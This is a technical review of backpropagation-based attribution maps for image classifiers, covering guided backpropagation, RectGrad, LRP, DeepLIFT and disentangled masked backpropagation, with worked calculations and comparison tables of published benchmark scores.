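Springenberg and colleagues proposed guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) because DeconvNet failed to produce sharp images for the higher layers of their network. They had replaced max pooling with convolutions, which left DeconvNet no switches to use. Their rule stops the signal if either z or R is negative. They argued that blocking negative signals excludes the units that decrease the activation being visualised. They also acknowledged that neither DeconvNet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient.

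Guided backpropagation is easy to add to existing software. Facebook Research's *Source code for torchray.attribution.guided_backprop* implements it by changing only the ReLU's backward function in ordinary backpropagation. The method is still in use. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to a network that classifies electrical recordings of the heart.

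RectGrad (rectified gradient) is a stricter rule from Kim and colleagues, who attributed noisy gradients to irrelevant features passing through the gates. A unit passes the signal back only if the product h · R, an estimate of how much the unit contributes to the output, exceeds a threshold τ. They set τ in each layer to a percentile q of these products, usually the 98th, so about 2% of units pass the signal on. At the pixels, they multiply the signal by the pixel values and set negative results to zero.

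They justify the product with the function h₁ + 10h₂ − 100h₃ + 1000h₄ at h = (3, 2, 1, 0). The largest activation, h₁, contributes only 3, and h₄, which has the largest weight, contributes nothing because its activation is 0. RectGrad keeps h₂, which contributes the most at 20, and drops h₃, whose contribution of −100 is larger in size but lowers the output.

With τ = 0, RectGrad gives the same map as guided backpropagation multiplied by the pixel values, apart from the final removal of negative scores. Most ReLU outputs are zero, so τ stayed close to 0 for q between about 20 and 80, and the maps hardly changed. When q was above 95, the maps showed only small details, such as the spots on a butterfly's wing.

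### The rules on the worked network

For the output y = 3p − 2q and the image (2, 1), the rules leave the following signals.

| | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal after p | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Signal after q | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal after a | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Signal after b | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal after c | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Signal at the pixels | (3, −5) | (3, 3) | (6, 0) |
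| Multiplied by the pixel values | (6, −5) | (6, 3) | (12, 0) |

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both drop the −2 at q, so unit a receives 6, b receives −3 and c receives 3. Both then drop the −3 at b. They differ at c, whose gate is closed for this image. DeconvNet ignores the gate and sends the 3 on, which lowers the signal at pixel 1 and raises it at pixel 2.

The two maps sum to 9 and 12, although the output is 1. Pixel 2 lowers the output by 5, yet DeconvNet gives it a positive score and guided backpropagation gives it zero. The original guided backpropagation displays the signal without multiplying it by the pixels. The maps here include that multiplication so that they can be compared with gradient × input, but it does not affect the argument.

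A second output, y′ = 3p + q, equals 4 for this image, and its gradient × input is (6, −2). Under guided backpropagation, the signal is 5 at a and −2 at b, so the rule again sets the signal at b to zero, and the map is (10, 0). When rescaled for display, (12, 0) and (10, 0) look identical. The outputs differ in how strongly pixel 2 counts against them, but this information passes through b as a negative signal, which the rule deletes in both cases.

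The rule's scores sometimes depend on the output being explained. For −3p + 2q, the negative of the original output, guided backpropagation drops the signal at p and a but keeps it at b, which gives (4, 2). Different units pass the signal because the signs have changed. Even so, both scores are positive although the output is −1, whereas gradient × input gives (−6, 5). In a large network, each layer has so many units that such differences can average out.

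### Recovering the image instead of explaining the class

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed this averaging in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They began with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a final layer, with all weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. They proved that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation through this network returns approximately the input image for every logit.

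Consider one patch of the image, u, and let the filters w_i slide over it. If v_i is the weight connecting filter i's unit at this position to the chosen logit, the guided signal that returns to the patch is

Σ_i ReLU(v_i) · 1[w_i·u > 0] · w_i,

where the middle factor is the gate. The first factor is never negative, so its average over many filters is a positive constant. The gate keeps the filters that lie within 90 degrees of the patch. Random filters point equally in all directions, so among those that remain, the parts perpendicular to the patch cancel and the average points along the patch itself. Since v_i and w_i are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, which is the patch times a constant.

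Ignoring the borders, adding up the overlapping patches rebuilds the image if the patches have similar lengths. The choice of logit affects only v_i, whose average after the ReLU is the same for every logit.

The plain gradient uses v_i without the ReLU, and v_i averages to zero, so the map is noise. DeconvNet keeps the ReLU but leaves out the gate, so the filters average to zero and the map is again noise. Max pooling changes this because it mostly selects positions where a unit is active, so the switches act much like the gate. They don't match it exactly, and Nie and colleagues suggest this may cause the texture-like patterns in DeconvNet maps. In their experiments on the random network, DeconvNet produced noise without pooling and a recognisable cat with it.

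Small filters also help, because a small patch takes fewer random filters to reconstruct. On a colour image, about a thousand 3 × 3 filters are enough for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, guided backpropagation has to reconstruct the whole image at once. Even with 70,000 hidden units and an image reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, it gave a worse picture than it did for a convolutional network with 64 filters.

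Training changes this result because the filters no longer point in all directions. First-layer filters typically respond to edges, so patches without edges activate few of them and disappear from the map. The map is then a partial recovery of the image, showing the contours of the object and little background.

To explain why this partial image is the same for every class, Nie and colleagues examined VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. They found that the incoming weights of two units in the first fully connected layer had very similar histograms, and concluded that all units in that layer send nearly the same signal back to the pixels. This inference is the weakest step in their argument, since two sets of weights can have the same histogram but be arranged differently. Sarpong and Commey describe guided backpropagation's insensitivity to the weights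 as an empirical finding, which is the safer description for trained networks.

The experiments support the conclusion better than the histograms do. For 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen logits and measured the distance between the maps. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both random and trained networks. Noise alone could explain the gradient's large distance, but it less easily explains the small distances for the other two methods.

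They also combined trained and random layers. With trained convolutional layers, the guided map looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. Randomising the first convolutional layer alone made the map blurry. The map therefore depends mainly on the early layers, which all classes share.

In another test, a tiny change to a photograph made the network classify a panda as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on RectGrad, and most of its maps changed. They concluded that RectGrad is sensitive to the class, and noted that its product of activation and signal does not satisfy the assumptions of the recovery theorem. But changing the image also flips gates throughout the network, so a map can change for reasons unrelated to the class.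 A cleaner test keeps the image fixed and changes only the signal that enters at the top.

### Why positive relevance loses the class

Another group of rules gets rid of negative values earlier, when a unit's relevance is divided among its inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has a variant of this kind, called α1β0, and deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation use the same step. It is known as the z⁺ rule. If unit i in one layer has output h_i and feeds unit j in the next through the weight w_ij, then

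R_i = Σ_j ( [w_ij h_i]⁺ / Σ_k [w_kj h_k]⁺ ) R_j,

where [·]⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit divides its relevance among the inputs that pushed it up, in proportion to how much they did so. The process starts with the value of the logit. A unit with a closed gate has h_i = 0 and receives nothing.

In the worked network, only a contributes positively to p, and only b contributes positively to q. Unit a depends on pixel 1 alone, while unit b receives 2 from pixel 1 and 1 from pixel 2. A relevance of 1 at p therefore becomes (1, 0), and a relevance of 1 at q becomes (2/3, 1/3). For y = 3p − 2q, the rule drops q's negative contribution, so the map is (1, 0). For y′ = 3p + q, p receives 3 and q receives 1, so the map is (11/3, 1/3). Both maps are complete, but for any positive output weights, pixel 1 gets at least two-thirds of the total and pixel 2 never gets a negative score.

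Sixt and colleagues showed that greater depth narrows this range further. Their argument first assumes that a layer's fractions form a matrix Z⁺ with no negative entries, which is true by construction for the z⁺ rule. The whole backward pass is then a product of such matrices, Z₁⁺Z₂⁺…Z_n⁺, applied to the signal from the last layer.

The second premise is that multiplying the product by another non-negative matrix can't increase the largest angle between its columns, each of which is a possible map. Each new column is a mixture of the old ones with non-negative weights, so it lies between them. For example, a matrix with columns (2, 1) and (1, 2) has a cosine similarity of 0.8 between them, where 1 means the same direction. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives columns (5, 4) and (4, 5), with a similarity of 0.976. Multiplying by the original matrix again gives (14, 13) and (13, 14), with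 a similarity of 0.997.

The third premise, that the angle actually shrinks to zero, needs conditions. The theorem assumes an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices of bounded size that approaches a limit. The limit must not have a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. Under these conditions the product converges to a matrix of rank 1, one whose columns all point in the same direction:

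Z₁⁺Z₂⁺Z₃⁺… = c γᵀ.

Multiplying any vector v by the matrix cγᵀ gives c(γᵀv), which is the fixed vector c scaled by the number γᵀv. The last layer acts through v, so it can change only this number. Programs usually rescale a map before displaying it, which removes the number's size and leaves only its sign. The vector c still depends on the image and the early layers, so the map differs between images and can look sensible.

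The theorem proves convergence as layers are added but doesn't give its speed, which matters because a real network has a finite number of layers. In simulations with matrices shaped like those of VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that products of non-negative matrices converge exponentially. After seven multiplications, the columns were equal to within the computer's rounding error.

Fully connected layers meet the theorem's conditions, but convolutions meet them less well. A 1 × 1 filter never mixes positions, so columns for different positions stay orthogonal and convergence happens only within each position. Larger filters overlap, so convergence also spreads across the image, but more slowly. The later layers of a convolutional network can therefore still partly influence which areas are bright, even after they no longer affect the details within each area.

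### Measuring the convergence

To measure how much of this happens in practice, Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. They used 200 validation images. At a chosen layer they replaced the backward signal with two vectors of random numbers, sent both down to the input and computed the cosine similarity between them at each layer:

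similarity(r, s) = r·s / (‖r‖ ‖s‖).

A similarity near 1 means the original signal no longer affects the direction of the map. The image, the weights and the gates stay the same, so any difference between the two results comes from the signal at the top. The test used five random vectors per image and, in convolutional layers, computed the similarity separately at each position. It also applies to rules that the theorem does not cover.

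| Rule | Does the rank-1 theorem cover it? | Did the random signals align? |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺ rule (LRP α1β0, deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation) | Yes | Yes, fastest |
| LRP with some negative relevance (α2β1, α5β4) | No | Yes, but α5β4 less strongly on VGG-16 |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | No, separate and partly empirical argument | Yes |
| DeconvNet, guided backpropagation, RectGrad | No, they rectify the signal | Yes |
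| Basic LRP (the same as gradient × input in a plain ReLU network) | No | No |
| DeepLIFT | No | No |

The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every rule that aligned except α5β4, whose similarity was lower. In the small network, the median similarity for LRP α1β0 was above 0.999999, so even six layers were enough for alignment. One example on VGG-16 used a picture containing both a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel. After rescaling, the absolute differences between the α1β0 maps for the two classes summed to 0.000371.

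PatternNet replaces the weights with estimates of the signal in the data, and PatternAttribution multiplies the weights by those estimates. Sixt and colleagues noticed that computing such an estimate resembles one step of power iteration, which turns any vector towards the dominant direction of a matrix. They could not prove convergence for PatternAttribution, and they based their argument on a single set of estimates.

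DeconvNet, guided backpropagation and RectGrad are insensitive to the class for a different reason. They leave the negative weights in place and remove negative or small values from the signal. This makes the backward pass non-linear, so it is no longer a product of fixed matrices and a theorem about such products does not apply. Sixt and colleagues refer to the image-recovery analysis for guided backpropagation.

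Their result for RectGrad, run at the recommended 98th percentile, contradicts the claim that it is sensitive to the class. They changed only the backward signal, so their test is more specific than the one with altered photographs. RectGrad may still identify useful pixels. In ROAR on CIFAR-10, where a lower score is better, Kim and colleagues measured 0.539 for RectGrad, 0.550 for guided backpropagation and 0.557 for the gradient. When they removed the lowest-scored pixels instead and retrained, the gap was larger, with 0.338 for RectGrad against 0.427 and 0.446. But a CIFAR-10 picture shows a single object, so neither test is likely to reveal insensitivity to the class.

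This also helps to explain why the problem went unnoticed for so long. Sixt and colleagues point out that the usual test collections have one class of object per image, and that people can always blame the network for a strange map. They add that the loss may be harmless in some applications, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan, where local features may be enough and nothing in the image is evidence for a competing class.

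### DeepLIFT and other attempts to keep the class

DeepLIFT compares each unit's output for the input image with its output for a reference image. It replaces each ReLU's gate with the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input, and multiplies these ratios backwards much as the chain rule multiplies derivatives. With a black reference image, its simplest version gives (6, −5) on the worked network, the same as gradient × input.

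It avoids convergence because positive and negative relevance can turn into each other. DeepLIFT keeps them in separate vectors, r⁺ and r⁻. Leaving aside the mask that selects units whose output rose above the reference, the positive part at the next layer down is

(W⁺)ᵀ r⁺ + (W⁻)ᵀ r⁻,

where W⁺ and W⁻ hold the positive and negative weights. Negative relevance passing through a negative weight becomes positive, and the rule for r⁻ works the same way with the signs reversed. To test this explanation, Sixt and colleagues removed the exchange, so that r⁺ used only positive weights and r⁻ only negative ones. The positive chain then consists of non-negative matrices. In the negative chain, every pair of non-positive matrices multiplies to a non-negative one. Both should converge, and in the experiment they did.

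A rule that allows negative values can still lose information about the class. Simulated matrix chains converged even with some negative entries, and LRP α2β1, the most common setting with negative relevance, converged in real networks. Raising the share of negative relevance to α5β4 weakened the convergence on VGG-16 but made the maps noisier. The positive rules produce clean maps at least partly for the same reason that they are insensitive to the class.

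Several repairs change the rule only in the top layers of the network. One version of LRP uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the mostly positive rule in the convolutions. On VGG-16 its maps respond to new weights, but Sixt and colleagues found that the top layers could only brighten or darken whole areas. This version did not help on ResNet-50, which averages each channel over all positions before its last layer, so every position receives the same signal. The last convolutions in ResNet-50 also work on a 7 × 7 grid, which is small enough for a few filters to mix all the positions.

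Contrastive LRP subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class. Contrastive excitation backpropagation adds negative entries to the final layer. Both make the maps more sensitive to the class, but the layers below still converge. Adding more fully connected layers below the final layer would remove this sensitivity. Ruiz and colleagues adopted another remedy, learning a separate mask for each image.

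### Do the maps show information instead of scores?

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) defend the maps in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They argue that maps from guided backpropagation, RectGrad, LRP α1β0 and deep Taylor decomposition show the input information a network uses in its decision rather than how much each pixel matters, and that critics therefore judge them by the wrong standard.

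Their theory groups these methods into one family, called negative filtering rules. A rule belongs to the family if every deletion it makes increases the dot product between the backward signal and the activations of the layer below. Guided backpropagation does this at each step in the worked network. Without filtering, the dot product at every layer equals the output, 1. Dropping the −2 at q raises the dot product to 3 at the first hidden layer, and dropping the −3 at b raises it to 12 at the pixels.

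The maps also become more similar to the image. Zheng and colleagues define alignment as the cosine similarity between the map and the input. For the image (2, 1), it is 0.08 for the gradient (3, −5), 0.89 for the guided signal (6, 0) and 0.95 for the DeconvNet signal (3, 3). The filtering that increases alignment also breaks completeness, because it changes the dot product of the signal and the image, which is the sum of the map after multiplication by the image.

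Their first theorem extends the image-recovery result to the whole family, provided only that the random weights are equally likely to point in any direction. In a deeper network the signal and the activations are no longer independent, so the simple averaging argument fails. A second theorem covers this case. If the weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, a signal proportional to a layer's activations produces a map at least as well aligned with the input as a random signal does. Alignment in one layer can then carry over to the next.

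Much of this held in experiments on VGG-16. Alignment rose as Zheng and colleagues applied the rules to more layers, and it was higher for random weights than for trained ones. Weights drawn from a ring, which favours no direction, did about as well as normally distributed weights, while weights drawn uniformly from a square did worse. However, the trained weights were further from being at right angles to each other and varied more in length, so the second theorem's conditions fit a random network better than the trained networks people want to explain.

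Zheng and colleagues also tested the rank-1 explanation. They set most of the weights to zero instead of randomising the upper layers, and kept only 0.25% of the input units in a fully connected layer. The maps lost much of their content. They conclude that the rules are sensitive to some changes in the top layers, whereas they take the rank-1 theory to predict that the rules are sensitive to none.

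The theory doesn't predict quite that much. Its theorem excludes zero columns and columns at right angles, and deleting nearly all the weights can create both. The theory also allows the upper layers to control the brightness of whole areas in a network like VGG-16, and cutting off most of a layer's inputs could darken many areas at once. The test is good evidence that the kind of weight change matters, but explaining another class removes none of those connections.

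In another experiment, they began the backward pass with only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, and then with only the smallest 10% of its positive activations. The two maps differed when the pass began at a low layer, but were the same when it began at a high layer. Zheng and colleagues use this result against Binder and colleagues, who attributed the maps' stability to the influence of large activations. The result also fits the rank-1 explanation well, since a long backward pass would erase the signal it started with.

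The new interpretation answers part of the criticism. If a map shows which features pass through the early layers, replacing the last layer should not change it much. The interpretation also explains why such maps can do well on tests that remove the highest-scored pixels. Those pixels activate many units, so deleting them disrupts the decision.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a guided map contains enough information for a decision. They rescaled guided maps to the range of a normal image, fed them back into a CIFAR-10 network and compared the contributions to the class score with those from the original image. The results fell into two groups, and the network was more often correct about the original image in the group where the contributions stayed similar. This may help predict errors, but a guided map is an unusual image, and the comparison takes its class-specific weights from the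 last layer, not from the map.

*CASE* (2025) distinguishes maps that stay the same when the model's weights change from maps that stay the same when the target class changes. The alignment account mainly addresses changes in the weights. Zheng and colleagues do not compare maps for two classes of the same image in their main text.

A map can be wrong even when read only as showing which information the network uses. Guided backpropagation gives (12, 0) for y and (10, 0) for y′, which suggests that neither output uses pixel 2. But setting that pixel to zero raises y from 1 to 6 and y′ from 4 to 6. The network uses the pixel as evidence against both outputs, and the rule removes such evidence before it reaches the map.

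## Filter masks learned for one image: disentangled masked backpropagation

Disentangled masked backpropagation (DMBP) (Ruiz et al., ICCV 2021) runs two backward passes, one for evidence in favour of the class and one for the evidence against it, which guided backpropagation deletes. DMBP assigns the network's units to the two passes by searching separately for each image and class, rather than by following a fixed rule. It looks for an assignment that makes the total of the first pass high and the total of the second low.

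To reduce the noise in gradient maps, Ruiz and colleagues split the network's linear function for an image into three parts. One computes features that raise the output, another computes features that lower it, and the third, which they call nuisance, holds the rest. Only the first two contribute to the map.

### Two passes with complementary masks

Each unit i has a mask value σᵢ between 0 and 1. The positive pass multiplies the signal at the unit by σᵢ, in addition to the gate, and the negative pass multiplies it by 1 − σᵢ. A value of 1 assigns the unit entirely to the positive pass, 0 assigns it entirely to the negative pass, and 0.5 gives half to each. With a layer's mask values on the diagonal of a matrix Σ_l, the layer's matrix splits in two:

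Ŵ_l = Σ_l Ŵ_l + (I − Σ_l) Ŵ_l.

A convolutional layer has a separate mask value for every position in every channel, so the same filter can count in favour of the class in one part of the image and against it in another. This requires many values, since VGG-16 has about 13.6 million ReLU outputs for a 224 × 224 image, or 270 per pixel.

The positive pass uses the first term of the split at every layer, and the negative pass uses the second. Multiplying each pass's gradient by the image and adding up the products gives two numbers:

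y⁺ = w·(Σ_L Ŵ_L … Σ_1 Ŵ_1) x

y⁻ = w·((I − Σ_L) Ŵ_L … (I − Σ_1) Ŵ_1) x

The nuisance term is whatever part of the output these two leave out, y~ = y − y⁺ − y⁻. DMBP looks for the masks that minimise

y⁻ − y⁺ + |y~|.

The first two terms favour a low y⁻ and a high y⁺, and the third penalises masks that leave much of the output unexplained. DMBP makes the final map by adding the signals from the two passes at each pixel and multiplying the sum by the pixel value. The loss depends only on totals over the whole image, so an individual pixel can still get a negative score in the positive pass.

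The mask multiplies the signal at a layer's output. In a residual layer, that output already includes the input carried by the skip connection, so the mask scales both that input and the signal that went through the weights.

### What the nuisance part contains

With two masked layers, multiplying out the split gives four products:

Ŵ₂Ŵ₁ = Σ₂Ŵ₂Σ₁Ŵ₁ + (I − Σ₂)Ŵ₂(I − Σ₁)Ŵ₁ + Σ₂Ŵ₂(I − Σ₁)Ŵ₁ + (I − Σ₂)Ŵ₂Σ₁Ŵ₁.

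The positive pass computes the first product and the negative pass computes the second. DMBP drops the last two, which describe mixed paths that go through a unit assigned to the positive part in one layer and a unit assigned to the negative part in the other. With L masked layers there are 2^L products, and DMBP keeps two. Masking all 15 ReLU layers of VGG-16 gives 32,768 products, so 32,766 of them belong to the nuisance part.

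A network with a single masked layer has no mixed paths, so the two passes add up to the ordinary gradient whatever the masks are, and the map equals gradient × input. In a deeper network without biases, the difference between gradient × input and the DMBP map equals the map of the mixed paths, so any reduction in noise must come from leaving these paths out.

Ruiz and colleagues describe the nuisance part as non-discriminative features, but the formula defines it only as a remainder. A mixed path may contribute a great deal to the output. For example, the worked network has four open routes through its hidden units for the image (2, 1). Suppose the masks assign a and p to the positive part and b and q to the negative part.

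| Route | Contribution to y | Part |
|---|---|---|
| a → p | 12 | Positive |
| b → q | −6 | Negative |
| b → p | −9 | Mixed |
| a → q | 4 | Mixed |

The contributions sum to the output, which is 1. The mixed route from b to p is the strongest evidence against the class in the network, but DMBP treats it as nuisance because b and p belong to different parts. The route from a to q raises the output because it passes through two negative weights. DMBP also drops this route, whereas DeepLIFT would count it as positive because DeepLIFT lets relevance change sign at a negative weight.

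### The loss on the worked network

The gate of c is closed for this image, so its mask value has no effect. The other four units allow 16 combinations of on-off masks. The assignment in the table has the lowest loss of the 16, with y⁺ = 12, y⁻ = −6 and y~ = −5, which gives −6 − 12 + 5 = −13. The next best assignment, which swaps p and q, has a loss of −7.

The positive pass starts with 3 at p and sends 6 to a, which gives pixel scores of (12, 0). The negative pass starts with −2 at q and sends −2 to b, which gives (−4, −2). Adding the two gives the map (8, −2), which sums to 6, although the output is 1. The map also predicts the effect of removing either pixel less accurately than gradient × input does. Removing pixel 1 lowers the output by 3, but DMBP predicts a drop of 8 and gradient × input a drop of 6. Removing pixel 2 raises the output by 5, which gradient × input predicts exactly,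 while DMBP predicts a rise of 2.

This map is also the guided backpropagation map for y minus the one for −y: (12, 0) − (4, 2) = (8, −2).

DMBP allows fractional masks as well, and these can reduce the loss further. Since |y~| is the larger of y~ and −y~, substituting y~ = y − y⁺ − y⁻ simplifies the loss to

the larger of (y − 2y⁺) and (2y⁻ − y).

If the two passes add up to more than the output, only lowering y⁻ reduces the loss, and if they add up to less, only raising y⁺ does. When the masks allow a trade-off between y⁻ and y⁺, the loss is lowest where the two expressions are equal, which is also where y~ = 0. In the worked network, the passes add up to 6 with on-off masks, so the search should lower y⁻, which it can do by moving part of p into the negative pass, where p connects with b. The best value is σ_p = 16/21, or about 0.76.

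The table compares the exact solutions for the full loss and for two reduced versions that Ruiz and colleagues also tested on real networks. All three solutions have σ_a = 1 and σ_b = 0. The last column gives the infidelity over the three possible removals. For gradient × input, this infidelity is 3.

| Terms in the loss | σ_p | σ_q | y⁺ | y⁻ | y~ | Map | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
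| −y⁺ | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0 | −15 | (16, 0) | 139.7 |
| y⁻ − y⁺ | 1 | 0 | 12 | −6 | −5 | (8, −2) | 19.7 |
| y⁻ − y⁺ + \|y~\| | 0.76 | 0 | 9.14 | −8.14 | 0 | (3.71, −2.71) | 1.9 |

The penalty makes a large difference here. With fractional masks, the map is complete and has lower infidelity than gradient × input. It is closer to the true effect of removing pixel 1 but further from that of removing pixel 2.

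However, the zero in the nuisance column is misleading, because the mixed paths still make large contributions that happen to cancel: about 2.86 from a to p, −6.86 from b to p and 4 from a to q. Their map is (2.29, −2.29), which DMBP removes from the two pixels even though the nuisance term is zero. The penalty limits a signed sum, so it allows large errors of opposite sign at different pixels. Penalising the mixed paths pixel by pixel would prevent this, but it would also push the map back towards gradient × input, with all its noise.

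DMBP keeps a difference between classes that guided backpropagation loses. For the second output, y′ = 3p + q, the full loss gives (4.86, −0.86), so pixel 2 counts less strongly against y′ than against y. This agrees with the removal effects of −2 and −5.

These calculations show what the loss allows in a network with four active units and hand-picked weights, but they don't show how well DMBP works on a large network.

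### The published algorithm

The algorithm takes an image, a network and a target label. It has 13 lines:

1. Set the initial mask values, using the signs of the backward signals.
2. Run the network forward once and record the output y.
3. Begin a loop of 200 iterations.
4. Run a backward pass, multiplying the signal at each layer by Σ_l.
5. Compute y⁺ from the signals at the pixels and the biases.
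6. Run a second backward pass with 1 − Σ_l.
7. Compute y⁻ in the same way.
8. Subtract both from y to get y~.
9. Compute the loss.
10. Differentiate the loss with respect to every mask value.
11. Update the masks.
12. End the loop.
13. Multiply both pixel gradients by the image and add them to form the map.

The forward pass is outside the loop, so the gates never change. Line 10 uses derivatives of quantities that are computed by a backward pass. The derivative of y⁺ with respect to σᵢ is the signal that reaches unit i from above in the positive pass, multiplied by the value that the masked layers below would deliver to the unit. With a on and b off in the worked network, unit p gets a signal of 3 from above and a value of 2a = 4 from below, so the derivative is 12. The value of 4 differs from p's real activation, which is 1 because the real network subtracts b.

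The search keeps the masks between 0 and 1 by adjusting an unrestricted number t for each unit and computing the mask as the sigmoid of t, 1/(1 + e^(−t)). It uses RMSProp, a form of gradient descent that divides each derivative by a running average of its recent size. Ruiz and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.01 and no weight decay, and computing one map takes them about 20 seconds.

### Choosing the starting masks

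In preliminary experiments, random starting values sometimes gave poor results. The loss isn't convex, because each path's contribution is multiplied by the masks of all units along it, so different starting points can lead to different solutions. Neutral starting values have another drawback in a deep network, since if every mask in VGG-16 starts at 0.5, each pass multiplies every path by 0.5¹⁵, and the two passes together keep only about one part in 16,000 of the output.

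Ruiz and colleagues instead set the masks layer by layer, from the last layer down, while running both backward passes. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the signals that reach a unit in the positive and negative passes. The initial mask is

- sigmoid(2) ≈ 0.88 if s⁺ and s⁻ are both positive,
- sigmoid(−2) ≈ 0.12 if both are negative,
- 0.5 otherwise.

The justification is that, ignoring biases, y⁺ is a sum over the units of a layer, and each unit contributes s⁺ · σ · h. The activation h is never negative after a ReLU, so raising σ raises y⁺ when s⁺ is positive and lowers it when s⁺ is negative. In the negative pass, each unit contributes s⁻ · (1 − σ) · h, so a positive s⁻ is also a reason to raise σ. If s⁺ and s⁻ have opposite signs, the two passes favour opposite changes, and the mask starts in the middle. The formula is exact only while the layers below have no masks. With masks there, the value reaching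 a unit can differ from h, as it does at p, and can even be negative.

On the worked network, both signals are positive at a and p and negative at b and q. The rule therefore produces a softened version of the best on-off assignment, and the map before any optimisation is (5.90, −2.21). The resemblance to guided backpropagation extends to other networks. If the masks were exactly 0 and 1 and the two signals always had the same sign, the positive pass would be guided backpropagation for the logit, and the negative pass would be guided backpropagation for the negated logit, with the signs of the result reversed.

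The starting values probably influence the result strongly. RMSProp moves each t by roughly the learning rate per step, with larger steps at the start, so 200 steps can shift it by two or three units. That can raise a mask from 0.5 to about 0.9, but it is barely enough to bring one that starts at 0.88 below 0.5. DMBP is therefore probably closer to refining two guided passes than to searching freely over all masks.

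### Biases in the search and in the map

Ruiz and colleagues derive Srinivas and Fleuret's formula for networks with biases by expanding the layers one at a time. A bias in an early layer reaches the output through the gates and masks of all the later layers, so lines 5 and 7 add the product of each bias and its signal to y⁺ and y⁻.

The final map leaves these products out. The search can therefore choose a mask because of a bias contribution that the map omits, and the map may not sum to the output even when y~ = 0. If unit p in the worked network has a bias of 1, as in the earlier example, the best masks and the map, (3.71, −2.71), stay the same. The map still sums to 1, but the output is 4.

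The size of this gap depends on the network. *DeepMaps visual explanations*, a workshop paper that proposes an alternative to FullGrad, reports that the biases of the original VGG-16 contribute very little to its class scores. The gap is probably larger for ResNet-50, because its batch normalisation adds implicit biases.

### Which parts of the loss improve the scores

Ruiz and colleagues tested DMBP with ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on the validation images of ImageNet and PASCAL VOC. They used the insertion score and, on VOC, the complementary insertion score, which tests the pixels with the lowest scores. On ImageNet, they compared loss functions using 5,000 images, five from each class.

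| Data and network | Score | No masks | Maximise y⁺ | Also minimise y⁻ | Full loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, VGG-16 | Insertion | 0.36 | **0.62** | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| VOC, VGG-16 | Complementary | 0.09 | 0.06 | **0.18** | 0.16 |
| VOC, ResNet-50 | Insertion | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.59 | **0.61** |
| VOC, ResNet-50 | Complementary | 0.15 | 0.15 | **0.22** | **0.22** |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | Insertion | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.37 | **0.39** |
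| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Insertion | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.51 | **0.57** |

Most of the gain in the insertion score comes from maximising y⁺ alone. On VOC with VGG-16, doing only this scores higher than using the full loss (0.62 vs. 0.57), perhaps because the insertion score depends mainly on finding the most positive pixels.

The negative term mainly improves the complementary score, which rises from 0.06 to 0.18 for VGG-16 and from 0.15 to 0.22 for ResNet-50. On this score, the positive-only loss is no better than using no masks, and is worse for VGG-16. This supports using a second pass, at least to the extent that evidence for one labelled class counts against another.

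Adding the nuisance penalty improves the insertion score by 0.02 to 0.06 in all four settings. It slightly lowers the complementary score for VGG-16. The penalty therefore seems useful in practice, although we cannot tell from the scores whether the mixed paths have become small or cancel each other out.

### Comparison with eleven other methods

The main comparison includes seven gradient-based methods. One is the plain gradient, which Ruiz and colleagues multiply by the pixel values, as they do with the other gradient maps. Another is blurred integrated gradients, which averages gradients over increasingly blurred copies of the image. Grad-CAM and FullGrad use information from intermediate layers. The other two methods in the comparison are RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the class probability, and LPR, which also learns a backward rule but uses it to mask the image.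 Ruiz and colleagues wrote their own version of LPR because its code was not public, and used the default settings from the original papers for the other methods.

| Method | VOC, VGG-16: insertion / complementary | VOC, ResNet-50: insertion / complementary | ImageNet, VGG-16: insertion | ImageNet, ResNet-50: insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.36 / 0.09 | 0.30 / 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
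| Integrated gradients | 0.43 / 0.06 | 0.36 / 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 / 0.06 | 0.47 / 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Blurred integrated gradients | 0.36 / 0.08 | 0.27 / 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.41 / 0.07 | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.32 / 0.06 | 0.39 / 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.35 / 0.12 | 0.50 / 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
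| LPR | 0.40 / 0.07 | 0.40 / 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| RISE | 0.41 / 0.13 | 0.51 / 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| FullGrad | 0.28 / 0.10 | 0.44 / 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.35 / 0.13 | 0.51 / 0.21 | **0.48** | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| DMBP | **0.57** / **0.16** | **0.61** / **0.22** | 0.41 | **0.56** | **0.42** |

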